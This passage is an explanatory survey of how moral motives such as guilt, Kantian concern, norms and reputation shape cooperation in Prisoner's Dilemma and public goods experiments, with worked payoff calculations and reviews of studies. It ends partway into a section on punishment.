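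A Kantian weight of 0.10 is far too small to produce cooperation by itself, but it can be enough for someone who also feels guilt about exploiting a cooperator. In a simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, someone with Kantian weight κ and guilt weight h gets a utility of 5 − 4κ − 5h from exploiting a cooperator and 3 from cooperating. With the larger group's guilt weight of 0.35 and no Kantian concern, exploiting gives 3.25, which is more than cooperating gives. A Kantian weight of 0.10 lowers this to 2.85, and the person cooperates. For someone in the smaller group, exploiting still gives 4.6.

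In the Zürich result, the weight in the Kantian function had to be at least 0.8 to explain people who cooperated first and then matched, because the function included no other moral motive. The weight is much smaller in these estimates, which also allow for a dislike of inequality.

Binmore doubted that utilities fitted to one situation would predict what the same people do in another. Van Leeuwen and Alger tested this by fitting each person's weights to 17 games and predicting their strategy in the 18th. Random guesses would be right 21% of the time. Predictions based on self-interest were right 49% of the time, those based on envy and guilt 55%, and those that added reciprocity 59%. Adding the Kantian weight to envy and guilt raised the figure only from 55.2% to 55.5%. Moral and social motives therefore help to predict behaviour in new games, but the improvement is modest.

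When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that people dislike risk, the estimated Kantian weights rose to about 0.2, and models that included them predicted better than the others if there were only one or two types of people. But the guilt weights fell, and for about 40% of people they became negative, which would mean that these people enjoy being ahead. The reciprocity estimates in the original analysis were also odd, because one group appeared to feel less guilt about being ahead of someone who had treated them well. We can be fairly confident that people differ a lot and that many are not purely selfish, but less confident about the exact mix of motives.

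### Changing which option counts as moral

Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, argue that people who cooperate care about doing what they think is right, rather than about equality or total payoffs as such. They recruited 498 Americans online to play two games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could keep 10 cents or give it up so that their partner received 20 cents. In the trade-off game, a player chose between an equal split that gave three people 13 cents each and an unequal one that gave the player 15 cents, a second person 23 and a third person 13.

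Half the players read that choosing the unequal option meant "being nice", and the other half read that choosing the equal option did. In the first group, 6% chose the equal option, compared with 47% in the second.

The label also reversed the link between the two games. Among players who read that equality was nice, 49% of those who chose it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 23% of those who did not. Among players who read that the unequal option was nice, 36% of those who chose it cooperated, compared with about 15% of those who chose equality. That last group had only around 14 people, so the second difference could be due to chance. But Capraro and Rand found the same reversal when they replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. They found it again when they called the options "more fair" or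 "more generous" instead of "nice".

If cooperators had a stable preference for equality, they would have chosen the equal option under either label, and if they had a stable preference for larger totals, they would have avoided it either way. In another study, players saw what five earlier players had chosen. The link between the games hardly changed with whether most of the five had picked the equal or the unequal option, so the label doesn't seem to work by suggesting which choice is common.

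Some people may just do what they think the experimenter wants. Such a person would choose whatever the instructions call nice and might also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma to please the experimenter. Capraro and Rand accept that their wording pushes people towards an answer. They chose it to vary what seemed appropriate, but it also makes it hard to tell a wish to do right from a wish to comply. Complying was also cheap in the trade-off game, where choosing equality cost a player 2 cents.

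Many players did not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though most people surveyed considered cooperation the morally right choice. Only about 35% of players in the first study cooperated. When Capraro and Rand asked a separate group of 369 people which choice was morally right, 81% said cooperation.

Labels can also change behaviour by changing what people expect from each other. People cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". Capraro and Rand report that a 2012 study by Ellingsen and colleagues found such effects when players moved simultaneously but not when they moved in sequence. This suggests the name affects players' trust in their partners more than it affects their own preferences. The trade-off game is evidence that labels don't work only by changing expectations, because the other two people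 in that game make no choices.

Direct moral appeals also seem to increase cooperation. Capraro and colleagues cite several experiments, including one by Dal Bó and Dal Bó in 2014, in which cues that made the morality of a choice more noticeable had this effect. They also report that cooperation rates differ when the two choices are named "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B. In terms of payoff transformations, defecting seems to lower a person's subjective payoff by an amount that depends on how the choice is described, which a table of material payoffs doesn't show.

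### Confusion about the game

Some people may cooperate because they don't understand that defecting would earn them more, so the experimenters tested participants' understanding. In Zürich, the session did not start until every student had answered the control questions correctly. The Tilburg participants had to pass a quiz, and Capraro and Rand excluded anyone who failed a question about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

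The pattern of replies is stronger evidence against confusion. If confused second movers chose at random, they would be as likely to do the opposite of the first mover as to match. In Zürich, 36 students matched and six did the opposite. In the California games with symmetric payoffs, people cooperated five to fourteen times as often with a cooperator as with a defector. Confusion could explain some of the 9% who always cooperated in Zürich, but it can't easily explain most of the conditional cooperators.

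People may also understand the payoffs but act on habits from everyday life, where they usually meet the same people again and reputations matter. A quiz can't rule this out. Binmore's suggestion that moral behaviour fades with experience is also hard to test in experiments where people get no feedback until the end.

### Avoiding the moral choice

Other sceptics accept that people understand the game but doubt that they want to help. Many of the relevant experiments use the dictator game. In one by John List, which Capraro and colleagues describe, dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and dictators could give the recipient up to $5. About 70% gave something. When List also allowed dictators to take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Dictators who gave because they wanted the recipient to have more money should still have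 given when they also had the option to take.

Dana, Cain and Dawes let people in a dictator game pay $1 to avoid deciding how to share the money, and some did. Neither selfishness nor altruism easily explains this, since a selfish person could have stayed and kept everything, and an altruist could have stayed and given the dollar away. It makes sense if people feel bad about refusing to share when someone expects it, but would rather not face the choice. So they do have a moral motive, but it doesn't always benefit anyone else.

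Critics call the opportunity to be selfish without feeling selfish "moral wiggle room". People can create it by not finding out how their choices affect others, or by leaving a decision to chance and then cheating. *The Economics of Morality and The Fabric of Social Sciences* (Minnameier, 2025) describes an experiment by Batson and colleagues in which participants had to divide one pleasant and one unpleasant task between themselves and another person. Most chose to flip a coin in private, and 90% of them reported that it had come out in their favour.

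Minnameier argues that moral rules need sanctions to work, and that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even people with moral motives learn to defect because cooperating invites exploitation. This may be true of people who choose simultaneously or move first, but it can't explain why second movers defect after their partner has cooperated, since they no longer risk being exploited. In Zürich, slightly more than half of the students defected in this situation.

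The avoidance experiments suggest that laboratory rates of conditional cooperation may be too high for many real dilemmas. In the laboratory, a second mover knows that the partner has cooperated, can see exactly how much the partner will lose from a defection, and has to choose. But a fishing crew can avoid asking how much the other boats lose from its extra catch.

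## Why agents who prefer mutual cooperation may still defect

When both players choose at the same time, a conditional cooperator has to guess what the other will do, and may defect because they expect the other to defect.

Suppose Row gets a bonus of m = 3 from mutual cooperation, on top of the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Row's utilities are those of an assurance game:

| Bonus m = 3 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
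|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6 | 0 |
| Row defects | 5 | 1 |

If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p to Row and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + 4p. Row therefore cooperates only if p is at least 1/2.

Even if Row knows that Column also prefers mutual cooperation, Row may defect because Column may doubt that Row will cooperate. In an example from the FAO, two fishermen each decide whether to put out one boat or two. Each gets 8 if both put out one boat and 2 if both put out two. If they choose differently, the one with two boats gets 6 and the other gets 1. A fisherman does better with one boat if he thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the other will also put out one, but he can't tell from the payoffs whether the chance is that high.

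### The least moral share

In a large population, people often don't know what the person they meet is like. Suppose a fraction x, the moral share, are conditional cooperators with the same bonus m, and the rest are selfish. People meet at random and play once, choosing simultaneously without knowing each other's type.

Selfish people defect whatever they expect. The most a conditional cooperator can hope for is that all the other conditional cooperators will cooperate, in which case a random partner cooperates with probability x. Cooperating is then worth x(R + m) + (1 − x)S, and defecting is worth xT + (1 − x)P. Cooperating is at least as good if

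x(R + m − T) ≥ (1 − x)(P − S)

The left side is the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, multiplied by the chance of meeting one. The right side is the loss from cooperating with a defector, multiplied by the chance of meeting one of those. Solving for x gives the least moral share at which conditional cooperators will cooperate:

x* = (P − S) / (R + m − T + P − S)

With the original payoffs and a bonus of m = 3 for mutual cooperation, an agent does better by cooperating only if the probability that the other agent cooperates is above x* = 1/2. A bonus of 5 lowers this threshold to 1/4, and a bonus of 2.5 raises it to 2/3. No bonus can lower it to zero, because cooperating with a defector always gives a lower payoff than defecting.

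If the share of moral people, x, is below x*, everyone defects. When x is 0.4, for example, 16% of random pairs consist of two moral people who would each get a utility of 6 from mutual cooperation but get 1 because they both defect.

If x is above x*, the conditional cooperators can all cooperate, but universal defection is still an equilibrium. Anyone who expects everybody else to defect gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, however moral the population is. A higher moral share reduces the trust required. With a share of 0.55, a conditional cooperator has to expect at least 91% of the other conditional cooperators to cooperate, compared with 63% at a share of 0.8.

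### Bonuses that differ between people

Real people probably vary in how much they value mutual cooperation. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (Dijkstra and van Assen, 2016) models this by giving each player a private bonus for mutual cooperation, which can be negative. In one example, T = 1.75, R = 1.5, P = 1 and S = 0.75, and bonuses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A player gains 0.25 by defecting against a cooperator, so the three quarters of players with a bonus above 0.25 would rather cooperate with a cooperator.

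Even in the most cooperative equilibrium, only half the population cooperates. People with bonuses between 0.25 and 0.5 prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, but not by enough to accept an even chance of meeting a defector. These people, a third of all those who prefer mutual cooperation, therefore defect.

When bonuses range from −1 to 1 instead, 37.5% of people still prefer mutual cooperation to exploitation, but they all defect. If they all cooperated, the risk of meeting a defector would be so high that only people with bonuses above 0.67, a sixth of the population, would want to keep cooperating. If only that sixth cooperated, cooperating would be worthwhile only with a bonus of 1.5, which is higher than anyone's.

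### Isolation and assurance in large groups

Sen distinguished two many-player problems in a 1967 discussion of how much a society should save. One, which he called the isolation paradox, is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the assurance problem, each person prefers to cooperate if everyone else does, but not otherwise.

In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the economist Peter Hammond (2008) describes the isolation paradox and the assurance problem for a very large population. Let γ be the proportion who cooperate. The utilities of cooperating and defecting both rise with γ, and in both situations defecting gives higher utility whenever γ is less than 1. The situations differ only when everyone cooperates (γ = 1), where defecting still gives higher utility in the isolation paradox but cooperating does in the assurance problem.

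The ten-boat lake is an isolation paradox because a crew always earns $70 more by overfishing. Suppose each crew also gets satisfaction worth $100 if all ten keep to the limit, and none if even one crew breaks it. The lake is now an assurance problem, and a crew will keep to the limit only if it thinks there is at least a 70% chance that all nine others will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 96% likely to keep to the limit. With a hundred boats, and satisfaction large enough that a 70% chance still suffices, each would have to be about 99.6% likely to do so.

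Hammond points out that one person in a very large population has a negligible effect on γ, so cooperation can become the better choice at γ = 1 only if its utility jumps at that point. The jump is necessary only because Sen's definition allows no defectors. Suppose instead that each crew's satisfaction from keeping to the limit is worth $12 for every other crew that does the same. This kind of assurance problem is much easier to solve, because a crew prefers to keep to the limit if at least six of the other nine do ($72 is more than $70).

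Hammond's main proposal changes agents' expectations rather than their preferences. He borrows the idea of "quasi-magical thinking" from psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who used it for people who act as if their choice influences an outcome although they don't really believe it does. Someone who thinks this way about cooperation acts as if their own cooperation will make more people cooperate. If only a fraction ρ (rho) of the population thinks this way, they can sustain cooperation among themselves only if u(C, ρ) is greater than u(D, 0), meaning that cooperating alongside the others who think this way is better than universal defection.

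On the original lake, without any bonus, four quasi-magical crews would be enough, the same number as under Parfit's rule. Quasi-magical thinking might explain some cooperation when people choose simultaneously, but not why second movers return cooperation, because their partners have already chosen.

### Not knowing how altruistic others are

Expectations also affect people who care about the other player's payoff rather than about mutual cooperation as such. Hashidate assumes that each player knows their own altruism weight a but not their partner's. Let q be the probability that Row assigns to Column's cooperating. Row cooperates if a is at least Row's expected loss from cooperating, divided by Column's expected gain:

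a ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

Column's own altruism matters to Row only because it affects q.

With the original payoffs, the weight Row needs in order to cooperate rises from 1/4 when q = 0 to 2/3 when q = 1. Because greed is greater than fear in this game, people are less willing to cooperate when they expect more cooperation from others. This leaves only one symmetric equilibrium if everyone has the same belief about how altruistic people are. If weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, about 54% of people cooperate in that equilibrium.

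When fear (P − S) is greater than greed (T − R), expecting others to cooperate makes people more willing to cooperate, which can make the expectation correct. In Hashidate's example, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. The weights players put on each other's payoffs are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, and all players know this. If they expect cooperation, a weight of 1/3 is enough to make them cooperate, so they all do. If they expect defection, cooperating takes a weight of 1, which almost nobody has, so they all defect. The two equilibria have the same payoff table and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic others are, and differ only in how people expect others to act.

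The uncooperative equilibrium in this example is easy to leave. If everyone came to expect that 10% would cooperate, 14% would want to. If they then expected 14%, 20% would, and so on until everyone cooperated. But the cooperative equilibrium exists only because the example leaves out people with weights below 1/3. Suppose weights ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Then even if everyone expected universal cooperation, only two thirds would cooperate. If they expected two thirds to cooperate, half would, and if they expected half, 40% would, and so on until nobody cooperated.

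Hashidate also drops the usual assumption that players have the same beliefs about how altruistic people are. In the game with T = 2, someone with a weight of 0.5 cooperates if they think there is at least a 2/3 chance that their partner will. Two such people can cooperate because both are optimistic, even if most of the population is less altruistic than they think. If only one is optimistic, that person cooperates and gets −2. Such optimism may fade with experience. In a 2024 study of repeated games by Gill and Rosokha, which Hashidate cites, people's beliefs about their partners strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate over time.

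Experiments haven't yet shown whether groups settle into different equilibria of the same game. Hashidate discusses an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, in which cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as R increased from 3 to 6. Greed was greater than fear in every version except the last, where they were equal, so none of the versions could test for this. Hashidate suggests having separate groups play a game in which fear is greater than greed, to see whether their cooperation rates cluster at a high and a low level.

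### Doubting one's own estimate

People may also distrust their own estimate of how altruistic others are. Hashidate represents this with a confidence level, θ. A player with a very high θ acts on their estimate. As θ falls, the player guards against error by assigning more probability to less altruistic partners.

In Hashidate's example, T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and the best guess is that weights are spread evenly from 1/9 to 1. Hashidate treats a belief as favourable to cooperation if it gives at least a 50% chance that the partner's weight is above 3/7. The chance is 64% under the best guess, but falls to 57% at θ = 20, 36% at θ = 5 and 1% at θ = 1. Hashidate concludes that cooperation unravels when θ is below about 10.28, the level at which the chance is 50%, even though the best guess supports cooperation.

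The conclusion doesn't follow for this game. The 50% test comes from the probabilities with which players would randomize in equilibrium if they knew each other's altruism, and Hashidate describes it as an approximation. Players' best replies imply that pessimism should make them more willing to cooperate, because greed (5) is much greater than fear (1). Someone who is sure their partner will defect needs an altruism weight of only 1/9 to cooperate, while someone who is sure their partner will cooperate needs a weight of 1.

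Hashidate's idea works better for a conditional cooperator. Suppose Row has a bonus of m = 3 and a best guess that Column will cooperate with probability p, which is above 1/2. If Row applies the same kind of caution to the utility of each choice, Row cooperates only if

θ ≥ 5 / ln(p / (1 − p))

θ has to be at least 12.3 when p = 0.6, but only 2.3 when p = 0.9. Caution favours defecting because cooperating can lead to the worst possible result, a utility of 0. (θ has the same units as utility, so doubling all the utilities would double both thresholds.) Hashidate proposes to test the resulting prediction that, among equally altruistic people who make the same estimate of their partners, the more confident ones should cooperate more often.

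### Talking and gathering a critical mass

Promises are useless between selfish players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can help people with assurance preferences. If Row and Column each believe the other's promise to cooperate, each wants to keep their own promise. The FAO therefore thinks that a small group whose members all have these preferences is very likely to reach mutual cooperation, since people in small groups usually have a chance to talk.

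Talk is less useful when types are hidden. A selfish Column would also promise to cooperate, because Column gets 5 if Row believes the promise and only 1 if both defect. A conditional cooperator who no longer trusts Row and plans to defect has the same reason to lie. Since everyone would make the promise, it doesn't reveal anyone's type, and it cannot produce cooperation when the moral share is below x*. Above x*, talk can still help conditional cooperators who would otherwise all defect, by giving them reason to expect cooperation from each other.

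The FAO argues that in larger groups, a leader's job is to mobilize enough contributors rather than to set a good example. On the lake where each crew's satisfaction grows by $12 for every other crew that keeps to the limit, one crew keeping to it alone won't persuade any others. But if a leader can get seven crews to start together, each will see six others keeping to the limit and want to continue, and the remaining three will want to join.

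### Moving in turn

If everyone answers defection with defection, letting one player move first can produce cooperation even when the moral share is below x*. A conditional cooperator who moves second no longer has to guess what the other player will do.

A selfish first mover gets P by defecting. By cooperating, they get R if the second mover is a conditional cooperator and S otherwise, or xR + (1 − x)S on average. They do at least as well by cooperating if

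x ≥ (P − S) / (R − S) = 1/3

A conditional cooperator who moves first also gets the bonus if the other player cooperates, so with m = 3 a moral share of 1/6 is enough. The table compares the two ways of playing.

| Moral share x | Both move at once | Selfish first mover | Conditional cooperator moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Everyone defects | Defects | Defects |
| 1/6 to 1/3 | Everyone defects | Defects | Cooperates |
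| 1/3 to 1/2 | Everyone defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Above 1/2 | Conditional cooperators may all cooperate or all defect | Cooperates | Cooperates |

If 40% of players are moral, nobody cooperates when both move simultaneously. When they move in turn, every first mover cooperates, and 40% of pairs reach mutual cooperation. But second movers get most of the benefit. First movers earn 1.2 on average, up from 1 when both move simultaneously, while second movers earn 4.2 because the selfish ones defect and earn 5. People may therefore be reluctant to go first.

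The threshold of 1/3 also depends on second movers always responding to defection by defecting. If all second movers in the Zürich experiment had done this, a selfish first mover would have had reason to cooperate as long as at least 20% of them returned cooperation. Because some students would have cooperated even with a defector, the required share rose to 45%, just below the share who actually returned cooperation. Unconditional cooperation can therefore give selfish people less reason to cooperate.

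Dijkstra and van Assen's model also predicts more cooperation when players move one after the other. They cite three experimental papers that found this effect and one, by Bolle and Ockenfels in 1990, that predicted it but did not find it.

### Norms as shared expectations

People who have never met or talked may still know what to expect from each other because they share a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, argues that a social norm consists of expectations and preferences that depend on them. People follow a norm if they know that it applies to their situation, believe that enough others follow it, and believe that enough others think they should too. Someone who condemns corruption may therefore still bribe an official in a country where everyone else does.

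In Bicchieri's account, norms "transform mixed-motive games into coordination ones", but only for people who expect enough others to comply. Without that expectation, they play the original game selfishly.

*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso 2020) gives Bicchieri's formula for the utility of someone who cares about a norm. This utility is the person's own payoff minus a sensitivity k times the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone other than the violator. If the norm is to cooperate with people who cooperate, a player who breaks it leaves the other with 0 instead of 3, and Row minds this loss whichever of them suffers it. If both defect, neither has broken the norm.

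| Sensitivity k | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 | −3k |
| Row defects | 5 − 3k | 1 |

If k, a player's sensitivity to the norm, is above 2/3, the game is an assurance game. With k = 1, Row must be at least 80% sure that Column will cooperate in order to cooperate too. A higher k lowers this threshold, but never to 50%, because a player who cares more about the norm also suffers more when the other player breaks it.

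A person who gets extra utility from mutual cooperation and a follower of Bicchieri's norm may behave differently after learning that most people defect. The first will still cooperate with a partner who has cooperated, but the second may no longer feel bound by the norm and may exploit that partner. Changing a game's name affected simultaneous choices but not sequential ones, which fits stable preferences better than a norm like Bicchieri's.

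Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, objects that accounts of this kind cannot fully explain why norms motivate people, because they treat norms as ways of selecting an equilibrium. Bicchieri's formula does leave this open, since it shows what someone with a given k will do but not why they have that k.

Most of the evidence that Bicchieri and Sontuoso review comes from other games. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao, people deciding how much money to give to a stranger learned what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants thought people ought to do, or both. Each kind of information changed how much people gave, but when the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done had an effect. This result supports Bicchieri's claim that people feel less bound by a norm when they think others are breaking it. Fear of exploitation can't explain the result,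 because the stranger had no choice to make.

A norm is also less useful when people can choose among several. Xiao and Bicchieri had an investor send money to a trustee, who could send some back. When both started with equal amounts, most trustees returned something. When the investor started with twice as much, most returned nothing, since keeping the money made the final amounts more equal. Outside observers agreed with the trustees that equality mattered more in this case than returning the favour.

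A norm shared within a group may not lead its members to cooperate with outsiders. In a 2007 Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Charness and colleagues, people were more likely to defect against members of another group when group membership was more prominent, for example because their own group was watching.

Even widely accepted norms may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In a 2013 study of public goods games, Reuben and Riedl surveyed outsiders, who supported two rules: that everyone should contribute as much as possible, or a fair amount relative to the others. Groups whose members could punish each other often followed one of these rules, but without punishment every group drifted towards contributing nothing.

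## How a moral minority changes what selfish agents do

In a single round where both players choose at once, selfish players defect no matter how many moral players there are. If the same two players meet for several rounds, a selfish player may do better by acting like a conditional cooperator for a while, so that the partner keeps cooperating.

### Reputation in a game with a known last round

A known last round seems to rule out cooperation between selfish players. Both will defect in the last round. In the round before, neither can influence what happens in the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, applies however many rounds the game has, as long as the players know the number. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for most of such a game and defect only near the end.

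Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues explained this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) by dropping the assumption that each player is certain the other is selfish. The idea is easiest to see in a two-round game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where x is again the share of players who are moral. Conditional cooperators now cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game. Nobody can tell them apart from selfish players.

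Suppose that all selfish players cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. One of them earns 3 + 5 = 8 with a conditional cooperator and 3 + 1 = 4 with another selfish player. A selfish player who defects in both rounds earns 5 and then 1, whoever the partner is. Waiting until the last round is therefore worthwhile if

8x + 4(1 − x) ≥ 6

which means that x is at least 1/2. When x is exactly 1/2, selfish players earn 6 on average and conditional cooperators 4.5, while universal defection would have given everyone 2. The selfish players gain more, but both groups are better off.

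When x is between 1/3 and 1/2, only some of the selfish players can cooperate in the first round. At x = 0.4, a third of them do. If more did, defecting in the first round would become the better choice, because it would more often earn 5.

With a third round, x = 0.4 is enough for every selfish player to cooperate in the first round. Defecting in the first round earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Cooperating earns 3 and leads into the two-round game above, worth 4.4 to a selfish player, for a total of 7.4. The lowest sufficient share is 3/8. Two thirds of the selfish players then defect in the second round, so a player who cooperates in that round has a 2/3 chance of being a conditional cooperator, up from 0.4. The required moral share is smaller in longer games because an early defector gains 2 points only once but gives up more rounds of cooperation.

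Kreps and colleagues prove a general result for a game in which only one player is uncertain about the other. Column thinks there is a chance q that Row can play only tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. With the payoffs used here, a selfish Row will also play tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if q is 10% and 602 if q is 1%. Kreps and colleagues note that these upper limits are loose, but the limits don't depend on the length of the game. In a thousand-round game, a 10% chance is therefore enough for more than 900 rounds of mutual cooperation, leaving aside equilibria that both players could improve on.

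The tit-for-tat player doesn't even have to exist. Suppose Column knows that Row is selfish, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column cooperates because that gives it a higher payoff than defecting.

The effect depends on what kind of moral agent the players think they might be facing. A tit-for-tat player returns cooperation even in the last round, when a selfish partner is about to defect. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who might enjoy mutual cooperation, which amounts to adding a bonus m, greater than T − R, to their payoff from it. If each player thinks the other may be like this, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. If everyone knows that Row is selfish, uncertainty about whether Column enjoys mutual cooperation doesn't sustain cooperation. Row will defect in the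 last round, so Column will too, even with a large bonus, and by backward induction both defect in every earlier round.

The same problem can arise in the two-round example. At x = 1/2, conditional cooperators with a bonus of only 2.5 would defect in the last round, so selfish players would have no reason to cooperate earlier. A moral minority therefore influences selfish players only if its members will risk being exploited in the last round.

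In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly by varying whether participants could build a reputation and how likely participants thought their opponent was to be altruistic or irrational. The model predicted behaviour well. Their results are better evidence for the model than the usual pattern of late defection, which has other possible explanations. For instance, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium without any moral players if the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

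### Four weeks of repeated dilemmas

People who play the whole game many times with new partners learn how many of the others are really conditional cooperators. Selfish players who expect defection in round 10 may start to defect in round 9, then in round 8, until cooperation unravels completely. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) called the evidence inconclusive after more than fifty years of experiments. *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Colman, Pulford and Krockow, 2018) found the evidence for a gradual decline unconvincing and pointed to a study from the 1960s in which cooperation recovered over hundreds of rounds.

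Most laboratory sessions are too short to settle the question. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) therefore had people play online every weekday for four weeks. Each day they played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner for each game and payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished. Those 94 played an average of 375 games and earned about $107.

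Cooperation unraveled at first. On the first day, over 80% of people cooperated in the opening round of a game, and cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 fell for several days. But after about a week, the round in which people first defected no longer changed noticeably from day to day. The overall cooperation rate stayed above 84% throughout.

The reason seems to be that 36 of the 94 people never joined in the unravelling. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, they cooperated until their partner defected. They earned less than the other 58 players on every day but the first. Most of those 58 cooperated up to some late round and then defected. In an exit survey, 38 people said they had deliberately kept cooperating as long as their partner did, and 33 of them were resilient cooperators.

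The selfish players' timing fits the reputation model fairly well. By the same calculation as before, with these payoffs selfish players gain by waiting until the last round to defect only if at least half of all players are moral. The resilient cooperators made up only 38%, so selfish players had reason to defect somewhat earlier, and on average they first defected in about round 8.

Mao and colleagues tested whether cooperation would last by simulating selfish players who learn from their past partners' behaviour. Without any resilient cooperators, the selfish players came to defect from the first round. When 40% of players were resilient cooperators, the selfish players most often started to defect in round 9, and cooperation was still stable after 4,000 games. Cooperation unravelled completely when resilient cooperators made up less than about 10% of players.

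Resilient cooperators never give up in the simulation, an assumption the experiment supports for only four weeks. Some people who began as cooperators did give up. One said partners kept cheating in the final rounds, and described defecting first in round 10, then 9, then 8. In a one-day experiment, this person would have counted as a conditional cooperator. The players were also split into two groups of fewer than 60 people that played daily, so each player must have met every other member of their group about seven times on average. They couldn't recognize each other, but some may have cooperated to keep the whole group cooperative.

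The 36 resilient cooperators may not all have had moral motives either. In the survey, some players mentioned their partner's welfare, some fairness or guilt, and some their own long-run interest, while others gave no reason. These differences in motive didn't matter to the selfish majority, because they were responding to the resilient cooperators' actions.

### Why contributions decline

In larger groups, cooperation usually breaks down. In a typical public goods experiment, people contribute a fair amount at first and then less each round. An obvious explanation is that a few selfish members contribute nothing and everyone else gradually follows.

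*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) tested this explanation with 140 students in Zürich. In groups of four, each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member. The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member's table counted for real money, so every student had a reason to answer honestly. They also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and in each round they estimated what the others would contribute.

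According to the tables, 55% of participants were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders who would never contribute anything. Another 12% raised their contributions as the others' rose, but only up to a point, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern. Contributions fell in all six sessions.

Most conditional cooperators turned out to be imperfect ones, who contribute more when others do but don't fully match them. The average table was close to this rule:

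own contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If the others contribute 10 tokens on average, this person contributes about 5. Suppose everyone follows the rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. Contributions then collapse even without free riders, falling from 8 tokens, roughly the first-round average, to 4.4, then 2.8, and eventually leveling off at about 1.7.

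In the experiment, contributions fell more slowly, partly because people adjusted their expectations gradually. Each new estimate was close to an average of the previous estimate and what the others had just contributed, weighted slightly toward the previous estimate. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated perfect conditional cooperators who formed their expectations this way, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When they used the students' real tables instead, the simulation closely matched the actual decline. They conclude that free riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it.

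So the selfish minority gets too much of the blame. The moral majority also behaves differently from the resilient cooperators, who fully matched a cooperative partner. A member of a large group can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider.

### How few selfish members it takes

A selfish minority can still prevent cooperation among people who would fully match each other. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) provides the main result and introduced the model in which people dislike being behind (with envy weight e) and being ahead (with guilt weight h). In a group of n people, each weight applies to the average difference from the other n − 1 members.

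Let r be what a contributor gets back from each dollar contributed. Contributing a dollar then costs 1 − r and reduces guilt by at most h. Anyone for whom r + h is less than 1 therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If more than r(n − 1)/2 members are like this, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, because contributors would earn too much less than the others.

On the ten-boat lake, a crew that gives up $100 by keeping to the limit gets $30 of it back, so r = 0.3 and a crew needs a guilt weight of at least 0.7 to keep to the limit. The critical number is 0.3 × 9/2 = 1.35. Two selfish crews are therefore enough to make the other eight overfish, however guilty those eight would feel about exploiting each other. If there is only one selfish crew, the other nine can keep to the limit, but only if their guilt weights are above 0.9. (This uses Fehr and Schmidt's assumption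 that envy is at least as strong as guilt.)

In a group of four with r = 0.5, a single selfish member is enough to make everyone contribute nothing. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from other games that about 40% of people have enough guilt to contribute in such a group. The chance that all four members do is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, so almost every group should end up contributing nothing. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. The model correctly predicts that most people will contribute nothing, but it underestimates how many will contribute.

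### Punishment by a few

Now suppose members can pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing everyone's contributions. Selfish members will not do this in the last round, since it only costs them money. But an inequality-averse member who has contributed has earned less than the free rider, and may gladly pay to close the gap.

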